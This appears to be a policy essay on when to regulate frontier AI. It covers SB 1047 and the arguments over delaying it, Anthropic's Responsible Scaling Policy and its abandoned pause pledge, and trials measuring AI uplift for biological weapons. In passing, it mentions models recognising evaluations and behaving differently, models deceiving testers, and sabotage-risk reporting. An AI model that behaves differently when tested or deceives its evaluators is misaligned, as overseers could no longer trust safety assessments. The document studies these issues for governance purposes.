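Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, argued for delay in *The Timing of AI Regulation* (2024), published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He called the bill "simply premature" and wanted to wait until the potential for catastrophe was more clearly demonstrated, which he acknowledged might happen soon. He argued that legislators could then base a bill on evidence and aim it at the most likely risks. He also thought the evidence would prompt action by the federal government, which he considered better suited to the job than California.

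Ball also worried that a law based almost entirely on speculation would set a precedent for regulating other new technologies in the same way, and that AI research had a history of booms that ended in disappointment. He had a hunch about where the current boom was going, but he did not think anyone's hunch, including his own, could justify an expensive policy.

Supporters of the bill replied that by the time the evidence arrived it would be too late. Ball answered that this makes sense only to someone who believes three things together:

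1. Future models will leap from being unable to do much harm to being able to cause catastrophic harm, at roughly the bill's figure of $500 million.
2. Those models will be uncontrolled.
3. Policymakers will remain indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the sudden leap the most believable of the three. The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the target's size and value than on the attacker's skill, so a model that became able to find weak points in valuable targets could do a lot of harm quickly. A model that could help make a biological weapon might let someone produce a more harmful version of an existing virus. Ball thought people overrated this danger, because making a weapon also takes equipment and laboratory work, but accepted that a model could give a motivated group meaningful help.

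Ball thought a loss of control much less likely, and he considered four ways it could happen. First, a developer might release a dangerous model as open source from the start, so that anyone could download it. But the model would cost billions of dollars to build, and he thought only a fanatic would spend that much and then give it away. Second, a company might keep its model private but control it badly. Ball replied that such companies can monitor how customers use their models, that OpenAI had already caught and reported malicious users, and that jailbreaking leaves a pattern of activity a company can detect. Third, open-source developers such as Meta and Mistral might copy a dangerous capability soon after the leading companies reached it. But they had investors and reputations to protect, and Meta had published detailed safety tests of its Llama 3.1 model. Fourth, a hostile state might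 build a dangerous model itself, in which case a lawsuit from California's Attorney General would hardly deter it.

He thought government indifference was the least plausible possibility. During the pandemic, the federal government had taken control of much of the economy and daily life within weeks. He admitted that it had handled slow-moving problems such as the national debt badly, but thought it reacted aggressively when it felt threatened. In principle, it could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to seize a laboratory's computers, intellectual property and even office furniture. California's legislature had taken SB 1047 a long way without any evidence of danger, and he expected it to go further if evidence appeared.

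### Do his opponents need all three beliefs?

They need less than Ball says. A rule comes too late if the time between convincing evidence and serious harm is shorter than the time a government needs to put the rule in force. Either a sudden leap in capabilities or a slow government may be enough to cause that. If a dangerous capability grew visibly over two years and legislators needed three to respond, the rule would be late without any leap. If a leap left only one month, even a government that could act in three would be late.

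Their argument doesn't depend on government indifference either, because a government can care a great deal and still be slow. SB 1047 had a determined sponsor and large majorities. If Newsom had signed it, most of its duties would have begun in January 2025 under California's usual calendar, 11 months after Wiener introduced it. The main penalties and the audits would have begun in January 2026, almost 23 months after its introduction. Ball's upper limit of 18 months falls between these two figures, which are for a bill that becomes law at the first attempt.

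Ball can fairly reply that legislators would move faster in an emergency. But in his example, the pandemic, the government acted once people were already dying. The premature-regulation argument depends on governments acting on a warning, such as a worrying laboratory test result, and a slow rise in test scores looks more like the problems he says governments handle badly. The emergency powers he mentions are also crude. Seizing a company stops it from releasing a model but gives its competitors no guidance on what a safe release would involve.

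The belief that dangerous models will be uncontrolled is closer to being necessary to the case for an early law. If developers kept every such model in their own hands, monitored its users and secured its weights, the law would have little left to prevent. Ball is also right that no state law can do much about a hostile government. But three other routes to losing control remain, and any one of them would be enough. If each had an independent 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 27 percent. Ball discusses private models almost entirely as products that customers might misuse. He does not consider that someone might steal the weights and run the model where the developer could not monitor it, or that a model might do harm without any user asking it to. The bill's definition of a safety incident included both.

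Asking what people "need to believe" also has a problem, because a legislature can reasonably insure against something it thinks unlikely. Suppose the three beliefs are independent and each has a one-in-three chance of being true. All three would then be true about 3.7 percent of the time. Take the invented figures from the earlier illustration, a harm of 1,000 and an early rule that costs 10 and prevents 30 percent of the harm, and assume the legislature can still act again later. The early rule then prevents about 11 of harm on average, slightly more than it costs. If each belief has a one-in-four chance instead, the rule prevents less than 5 and the legislature should wait.

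The independence assumption favors the supporters. A sudden, frightening leap in capabilities would push an indifferent government to act, so such a leap and government inaction probably coincide less often than multiplying their probabilities suggests. Ball's argument is strongest here, because the evidence that most shortens the time available also does the most to speed up the response.

Ball agreed with part of the bill. After the veto he told the podcast of the legal publication Lawfare that transparency about safety plans was "just a good idea", and in 2025 he supported SB 53, the narrower California law that followed. But he still thought lawmakers should respond to events. That year he told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that government in a democratic society is "sort of meant to be reactive".

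### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic's position was between Ball's and Wiener's, and it changed over the summer. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as it stood, but would if the committee made the changes Anthropic listed. It wrote that current systems were "in most cases not yet capable" of catastrophic harm, but that there was a strong likelihood they would be in the near future. It wanted some law because it did not think private companies had adequate incentives to manage the risk.

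Anthropic objected that it was too early for this kind of law. The July version of the bill would have let the state sue a company whose safety plan fell short of the required standard, even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic thought nobody yet knew what that standard should be, so officials could easily choose the wrong safeguards and make everyone adopt them. Its own Responsible Scaling Policy was less than a year old, and despite months of drafting, the company found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch.

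Anthropic proposed that the law require large developers to publish a safety plan and be honest about following it, but let them decide what the plan contained. If defects in the plan then contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability. This would let companies learn while the threat of damages kept them careful. But the most serious part of the law would apply only after a catastrophe, and liability is a poor deterrent against harm on that scale.

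By 21 August the legislature had accepted many of the changes. It had dropped the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and made the quality of a developer's plan a factor in judging whether the developer took reasonable care. It had kept the checks on cloud customers and the 72-hour reporting deadline, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days. In a letter to Newsom that day, Amodei (2024) wrote on Anthropic's behalf that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this.

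In its August letter, Anthropic also wrote that its work with experts on biological and cyber threats suggested that serious misuse could become possible "in as little as 1-3 years", between August 2025 and August 2027. It thought detailed, prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once the industry had settled on good practices. On these estimates, the danger could arrive a year or more before anyone knew how to write detailed rules against it. Anthropic therefore recommended passing an adaptable law at once, using outside auditors, incentives and required procedures, and prescribing specific safeguards later. It would have preferred a federal law, but was concerned that "Congressional action simply will not occur in the necessary window of time".

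Anthropic agreed with the opponents that the science was immature and that current models were mostly harmless. But it disagreed with them about how long Congress would take to act, and that disagreement was enough to bring it close to supporting the bill.

### The supporters' replies

About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They believed the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", including wider access to biological weapons, and said companies could feasibly test for such dangers. They seem to contradict Lofgren partly because the two sides were talking about different tests. She wanted standard evaluations that settle the matter with confidence, while the employees were content with tests that can reveal a serious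 problem. The bill required reasonable care in testing, not certainty.

Two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), responded to the company in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*. They accepted that "truly dangerous systems have not yet been built" but reached the opposite conclusion to Ball. In their view, only the absence of such systems had kept OpenAI's lapses from doing catastrophic harm. The lapses they listed included a release of GPT-4 in India that broke the company's own safety procedures. They pointed out that developers had already promised the White House and other governments most of what the bill required, and that the bill would make them prove they were keeping those promises. They also wrote that "we cannot wait for Congress to act", since its leaders had said they would not pass meaningful AI rules, and that Congress could override California if it later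 decided to legislate.

Wiener agreed with OpenAI that Congress would ideally deal with the problem, but he was sceptical that it would, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He reminded reporters that Congress had also failed to act on data privacy and social media, according to Brice (2024), *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*. He called the warning about companies leaving California a "tired argument", because the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state, wherever their offices were. He told those who wanted better standards first that a legislature that waited for complete clarity would never pass anything.

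### The veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September, but in his veto message he rejected much of the argument for waiting. He agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve or thought a state should leave national security risks alone. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

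Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or worse. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. His criticism of the size threshold is partly right. The state agency could have lowered the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million minimum training cost would have remained, so the law would still have excluded dangerous models that cost less to train. This is a reason for a wider law, but it doesn't explain why waiting would be better.

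Newsom's veto message addresses timing in its demand for evidence. He refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous month. He did not say what such an analysis would have to show, or who would decide whether it had. A 2025 committee analysis for the California State Assembly interpreted the veto as a response to the evidence dilemma.

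Senator Scott Wiener complained in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that the governor found the bill both too weak and too strong, and the risks both urgent and a reason for caution. He called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". He said the veto left developers with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", only unenforceable promises. But Newsom had committed to working with the legislature on another attempt, and Wiener said he would take part the following year.

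### What each side expected

Several of these arguments contain forecasts that later events can check. The right-hand column of the table turns each of them into a test.

| Who | Expectation in 2024 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, in Hyperdimensional | Governments will respond once a model shows it could cause catastrophic harm | Such a model appears, and 18 months later no binding rule on the danger is in force |
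| Ball, in Hyperdimensional | Companies such as Meta and Mistral will not openly release a model with catastrophic capabilities | One of them does |
| Anthropic | Serious misuse may become possible between August 2025 and August 2027 | The best models of August 2027 still give no real help with biological or cyber attacks |
| Anthropic | Congress will probably not act in time | Congress passes a binding law on catastrophic risk before such misuse becomes possible |
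| Newsom | Smaller, specialised models may become as dangerous as the largest | Dangerous capabilities go on appearing only in the most expensive models |
| Senator Scott Wiener's office | Voluntary commitments will "rarely work out well for the public" | Companies keep their commitments when doing so costs them a lot |

Ball also expected a new generation of models by early 2025, and thought the federal AI Safety Institute would probably test OpenAI's before release. If AI really was improving exponentially towards human-level general ability, he wrote, the new models should be the first to show catastrophic potential. If they did not, he saw no obvious need for much new regulation.

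He did not say when his 6 to 18 months begin. The fairest starting point is probably the day a developer or an independent tester first reports that a model has the dangerous capability, since that is the evidence he wanted legislators to wait for. He also did not say what a government must do to stop being indifferent. A hearing or a speech would meet the literal meaning of the word, but only a rule in force would protect anyone, so the table counts only rules in force.

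Nobody can check OpenAI's prediction that the bill would drive talent out of California, because Newsom vetoed it. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that OpenAI had earlier given a similar warning about the European Union's AI Act, and that the departure never happened.

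## Anthropic's if-then policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023, was the first framework of its kind. It is the best-known test of a 2024 prediction by Senator Wiener's office that voluntary commitments would seldom serve the public well. It also tests the premise that if-then commitments are enough while governments wait. Anthropic pledged to stop developing and releasing models if it did not have the right safeguards ready. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, without ever having paused under it.

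### Levels, thresholds and the pledge to pause

Anthropic wrote the policy for risks that did not exist yet. In the post announcing the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) recalls that language models did little more than chat in September 2023, but that it expected new abilities to bring new dangers, perhaps quickly.

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, a name that echoes the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models that existed at the time. A model that passed a capability threshold, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, which included a deployment standard against misuse by customers and a security standard against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to define them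 once it knew more about the models that would need them.

Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level. The company called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation.

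A footnote weakened the pledge. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. A rival could easily have met that condition, since the leading companies are usually only months apart. If Anthropic did lower its safeguards, it would have to make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

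The pledge also depended on noticing the threshold in time. Anthropic at first tested its models every three months, and the policy called for a safety buffer. In a review of the first year, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, the company admitted several lapses. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as giving it several attempts and keeping the best. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the buffer, because it could not confidently predict with its methods how far away the danger was. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and lengthened the interval between tests to six months. The missing buffer is the most worrying lapse, because the premise that evidence will come before harm depends on having one.

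Anthropic has revised the policy seven times.

| Version | In effect from | Main changes to the if-then commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Sets up the AI Safety Levels and the pledge to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Six months between tests instead of three; a broader escape clause |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; splits the AI research threshold in two |
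| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrows the range of insiders that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the pledge to pause; adds a safety roadmap and regular risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; states that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the trust that helps oversee Anthropic request outside review of risk reports |
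| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

Version 3.3 appears to still be in force. It was the newest version on Anthropic's page at the start of July 2026, and the changes listed in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, seem to match versions 3.1 to 3.3. In mid-November, *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no entry on the page later than that report.

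### The hope of persuading others

Anthropic hoped the policy would make its staff build safeguards faster by treating them as a condition of launching a model. It also hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that governments would later draw on it when writing laws.

Anthropic also expected the thresholds to persuade people. If it found that a model could guide someone through the whole production of a biological weapon, it would install the safeguards on its own models, publish what it had learned, and use that evidence to urge other companies and governments to require the same safeguards. Anthropic already knew that it could not build some of the later safeguards alone, such as protection against misuse by hostile states. It hoped that by the time models needed them, the world would see the danger and governments would help.

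The premature-regulation argument relies on the same order of events. Anthropic was better placed than almost anyone to follow that order, because it had the models, the test results and a public commitment to act on them.

### What worked

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. It had not established that any of its models had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it could no longer be confident that none had. An if-then commitment should work this way when the evidence is unclear.

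Anthropic's plan from October 2024 described four layers of protection against misuse. The company would vary access depending on the user, and classifiers (separate AI systems that look for dangerous content) would check the user's request and the model's answer as it appeared. Other systems would review conversations afterwards, and a response team would fix any jailbreak that got through. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with the policy and could run the safeguards at reasonable cost.

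But Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the month it came into use. The standard had already excluded theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It called this a minor revision, and the change may have been sensible, since such people are very hard to stop. Still, it shows how easily a company can weaken its own commitment.

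OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within a few months, and by early 2026 eleven companies besides Anthropic had one, according to Williams and Freund. Some also built classifiers against biological weapons. It is uncertain how much of this Anthropic caused, because METR was promoting the same idea at the time. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then began to require large developers to publish such frameworks, though the laws let developers decide much of what the frameworks contain.

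The commitments held for a while, and they spread. But Anthropic put in place safeguards it could manage, and nobody learned whether it would keep the most burdensome part of its promise.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the pledge

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a comprehensive rewrite and gave three main reasons.

The thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than Anthropic expected. Models clearly came close to them, but the company often could not tell whether they had crossed. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but it had no strong case that the risk was high either. It could still install the safeguards on its own models, but such uncertain evidence did little to persuade rivals and governments.

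Governments had also been slow to act. Anthropic wrote that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that serious discussion of safety had not gained traction at the federal level. It still thought that governments could and should act, but described this as a long-term project and "not something that is happening organically" as AI crosses thresholds. Anthropic had counted on governments acting once evidence appeared, but after two and a half years it reported that the evidence had been murky and that governments had mostly not responded. A defender of waiting can reply that governments were right not to act on murky evidence, but then can't also assume that thresholds will give a clear signal.

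The last reason was that no company could build the strongest safeguards alone. RAND, an American research institute, defines five levels of security for model weights. The fifth is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND says reaching it is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels in its own policy so loosely that it would always comply, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

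Competition was behind all three. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others carried on, less careful companies would take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. On this view, a unilateral pause would not make the world safer and might make it less safe.

Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep at least the ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, and will try to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. RAND's fourth security level, which would protect model weights from most state-backed thieves, has moved to the industry recommendations. So has the requirement to make a strong argument, at certain thresholds, that a model won't make catastrophe significantly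 more likely. Version 3.0 also omits cyber operations, which the old version listed only as a capability under assessment.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of nonbinding goals on which it grades itself, and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why it decided to go ahead with them. Anthropic can conclude in a Risk Report that the danger across the industry is unacceptably high and still continue to build.

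Williams and Freund were at first somewhat negative about the rewrite but later warmed to it, because no other frontier company explained its decisions in such a structured way. They point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. But they think a Risk Report is a much weaker signal than a pause, because a company that stops work and loses money shows that it believes its own warnings. They thought such a pause might have pushed others to solve the competition problem. They also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic reasons, the company should press harder for regulation than it was doing in early 2026.

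### The cost of declaring a threshold crossed

Another justification for the rewrite, which Williams and Freund describe, is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to find danger. If a model's test results are unclear and the company decides that the model has crossed a high threshold, it must build very expensive safeguards or stop work while its rivals continue. If it decides that the model falls just short, it can carry on as before. The same company runs the tests, interprets them and pays for the result. Even without lying, it would give the public a misleading picture of the risk by settling each doubtful judgement the cheaper way.

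The escape clause would have created a similar temptation. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and invoked the clause, it would have had to argue that its model added little to the danger competitors already posed, even if that was untrue. Williams and Freund compare this with actually pausing and with openly dropping the pledge, and conclude that dropping it was the best of the three.

Anthropic's conduct in May 2025 eases this worry somewhat, since it accepted the ASL-3 duties without being sure they were required. But those duties were affordable. The temptation to avoid safeguards grows with their cost, and the most expensive ones apply at the levels where a mistake would matter most.

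A conditional law would not automatically remove this incentive. It would bind rivals too, but only once their models reached the threshold, so the leading company would still lose some of its lead by crossing it first. SB 1047 would also have left developers to judge their own models. The remedy is to give the judgement to someone who loses nothing if a model is found to have reached the threshold, such as a government tester or an outside auditor with full access. A company can bring in such a person voluntarily, but only a law can stop it from ending the arrangement later.

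### Was it a broken promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the 2024 primer on if-then commitments, later joined Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0. He acknowledges that the biggest change in version 3.0 is the move away from implied promises to pause. He argues that voluntary pauses were never the main point, and that his earlier essays presented if-then commitments as a route to public policy and generally discussed escape clauses. He also thinks anyone should have expected a completely new kind of risk framework to change dramatically, and says he would never have agreed that only the details would change.

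Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that builds online forums for people working on AI safety, accuses Anthropic of breaking its word. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out, and that none of them said it depended on rivals doing the same. He exempts Karnofsky, whose comments to him he found consistent. Habryka thinks a company has not committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes.

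The written record partly supports both sides. Karnofsky's primer did describe an escape clause, and Anthropic's policy contained one. But the pledge was prominent and the clause was in a footnote. Williams and Freund, who largely accept Anthropic's reasons for the change, agree that the company gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. For the premature-regulation argument, blame matters less than the outcome. Even on Karnofsky's reading, the promise was never strong enough to replace a law.

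Habryka also thinks the larger strategy failed. Around 2023, people worried about AI could have asked governments directly to slow it down, for example by limiting the computing power that companies may use for training. Instead, most of the effort went into a conditional system, with evaluators supplying the "if" and companies the "then". He estimates that about 60 percent of talent and funding moved to such plans, though others in the field think that figure is too high. He argues that politicians have been less interested in this approach than in direct limits on AI.

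Karnofsky disagrees. He accepts that the political will to slow AI down has fallen well short of his hopes, but says he has seen almost no appetite for immediate limits, and thinks the past few years have been even more discouraging for campaigns to pause now. Neither man can prove his case, because nobody tried the direct approach with the same money and people.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, takes a position between them. He maintains that the old policy did make clear when Anthropic would pause. But he says he always thought such policies would reduce risk mainly by turning into regulation, and when Anthropic published version 3.0 he considered that extremely unlikely. He therefore thinks people should expect less from such policies, and he sees the new version as a switch to a strategy based on transparency.

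Hubinger's view is a problem for the case for waiting, because some of the people who made and defended the promises were counting on law to make them work. If each side relies on the other to act first, the promises lapse with nothing to replace them. When Anthropic's pledge ended, Congress had passed no binding law on catastrophic risk.

Another criticism, called "retroactive if-then commitments", is based on the thresholds people would have chosen several years ago. A list drafted in 2020 might well have included a model that writes and runs its own software, or one that deceives its testers. Models have since done such things, and developers continued development. The proposal is to honour those hypothetical commitments now by pausing development until researchers agree on what safeguards the models need.

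The old thresholds may have been bad ones. Models that write software have not caused a catastrophe, so a pause at that point might have sacrificed a great deal and prevented little. A threshold is only a guess about where danger begins, and people should correct bad guesses. But the people who correct the guess are usually those the threshold would stop, and they do it as the model arrives.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is an example of this, because the company removed it just as its models were reaching it. From March 2025, the policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to publish an "affirmative case" arguing that it had identified the most immediate risks from misaligned models and reduced them to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude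 Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only the higher one, which is crossed when AI doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic didn't ignore the danger, since it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5.

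### The threshold and the delay of November 2026

Later that year Anthropic reached the harder threshold too. The policy defines it as making in one year the progress that would otherwise take two, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the speed-up. Anthropic can meet the definition by either expecting or observing such a doubling. In its August 2026 risk report, the company put the acceleration at less than twofold.

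METR checked that part of the report with access to the private version, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers outside the company could therefore hardly settle the matter.

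Anthropic then changed its assessment in the prospectus for its share sale. The first filing, on 26 October, warned investors that the company might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later Anthropic added that this had already occurred. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A company is legally liable to investors for a misleading prospectus, so the clearest public statement that Anthropic had met one of its own thresholds appeared in a document covered by a binding rule.

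Anthropic's admission about past acceleration is a strong reason not to expect to see danger well in advance. Anthropic knows more about its own research than any regulator would, and it still noticed the acceleration late. Its willingness to rely on forecasts is sensible, because measurements of progress describe research already done, but outsiders can't easily check a forecast, especially a redacted one.

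Under the old policy, a declaration like this would have obliged Anthropic to have stricter safeguards ready or to pause, unless it used the escape clause. Under the new policy, it commits the company to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap. Anthropic declared the threshold crossed after the change had reduced what the declaration required of it. The timing fits the perverse-incentive account, although faster progress could also explain it.

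On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he wanted the time to improve security and alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects including alignment.

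The company had just met a threshold, but Amodei does not mention one in his explanation. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic decided to require a higher standard than it had at that time. Version 3.1 of the policy had already made clear that the company could pause whenever it saw fit, but nothing in the policy's known terms required it to.

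The delay is therefore a point in favour of voluntary restraint, and a bigger sacrifice than the ASL-3 safeguards. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, and writes that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely and would stop if it "ever came to believe differently". This is a kind of if-then commitment, triggered by the company's own opinion.

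He also asks for laws. Ortutay reports that he wants a way to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This closely resembles the pledge Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier, but it would apply to every company and Anthropic could not withdraw it.

A model by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests that the delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The figure is much smaller than six weeks because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. It doesn't measure what the security and alignment teams achieve with the extra weeks, which was the stated purpose of the delay.

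The same group expects more from another of Anthropic's steps. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, a restriction it describes as an experiment. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the offer hopelessly inadequate in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei proposes that a law should start with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project expects this to delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work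 by three and a half to five months.

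## Testing for biological weapons risk

Researchers have studied biological risk more than any other capability threshold, so it is the fairest test of the premise that evidence will appear before harm does. By 2026 they could draw on knowledge tests, planning exercises and a large laboratory trial. Yet when Anthropic rewrote its policy that February, it still placed its models in a "zone of ambiguity" between safe and dangerous.

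### Ruling danger out and showing it

A developer can rule out danger by showing that a model lacks some ability an attacker would need. Showing that a model is dangerous requires evidence of what researchers call uplift, meaning that people can do harmful things with the model that they could not do without it.

Quick knowledge tests can rule out danger, but, as Karnofsky warned, only until models pass them. Passing doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because answering questions about virology is not the same as coaching someone through the practical work.

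By 2025, virology tests no longer offered the same reassurance. The biosecurity group SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure the ability to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Human experts score about 22 percent. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic reports a score of 48 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time. But Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model that Anthropic considers weak enough to leave under its lighter ASL-2 safeguards, scores 40 percent. Because every model beats the experts, Anthropic now reports the score only to follow the trend. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), likewise concludes that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, though a harder set still separates stronger models from weaker ones.

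Benchmarks also leave out the person using the model. A February 2026 study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on biology problems that are solved on a computer, without a laboratory. Those with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer.

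Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists this "evaluation awareness" among the issues the company had to consider before trusting its assessment of Opus 4.6.

### Anthropic's planning trial

In 2025 Anthropic tried to measure uplift more directly by giving groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, lists no such trial for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI as of July 2025.

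The group using only the internet scored 25 percent, according to Anthropic's February 2026 report. People using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent, plus or minus 11 points, and people using the stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent, plus or minus 13. Opus 4 multiplied the score by about 2.5, below the 2.8-fold threshold Anthropic had set for its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. All the participants still made errors serious enough to make their plans fail.

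With a control score of 25 percent, a 2.8-fold uplift means a score of 70 percent. That is within Opus 4's margin of error, so the trial was too small to establish whether the model was above or below the threshold. It was large enough to show that Sonnet 4, the weaker model, was below it, because the top of that model's range was 53 percent.

Anthropic had not repeated the trial on Opus 4.6 by February 2026. Its strongest models get ASL-3 safeguards anyway, so it saves these expensive trials for less capable models, to decide whether they need the safeguards too. This is a sensible use of a company's money, but it leaves the company no reason to keep measuring how much its best models help a novice. A legislature that wants proof of danger before acting will therefore not get it from these trials.

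### The laboratory trial

Writing a plan is very different from doing the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest and longest randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do that work. The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Over eight weeks the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked without written instructions or human help on five tasks that were harmless stand-ins for steps in building a virus. The staff who judged the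 results did not know which group each sample came from.

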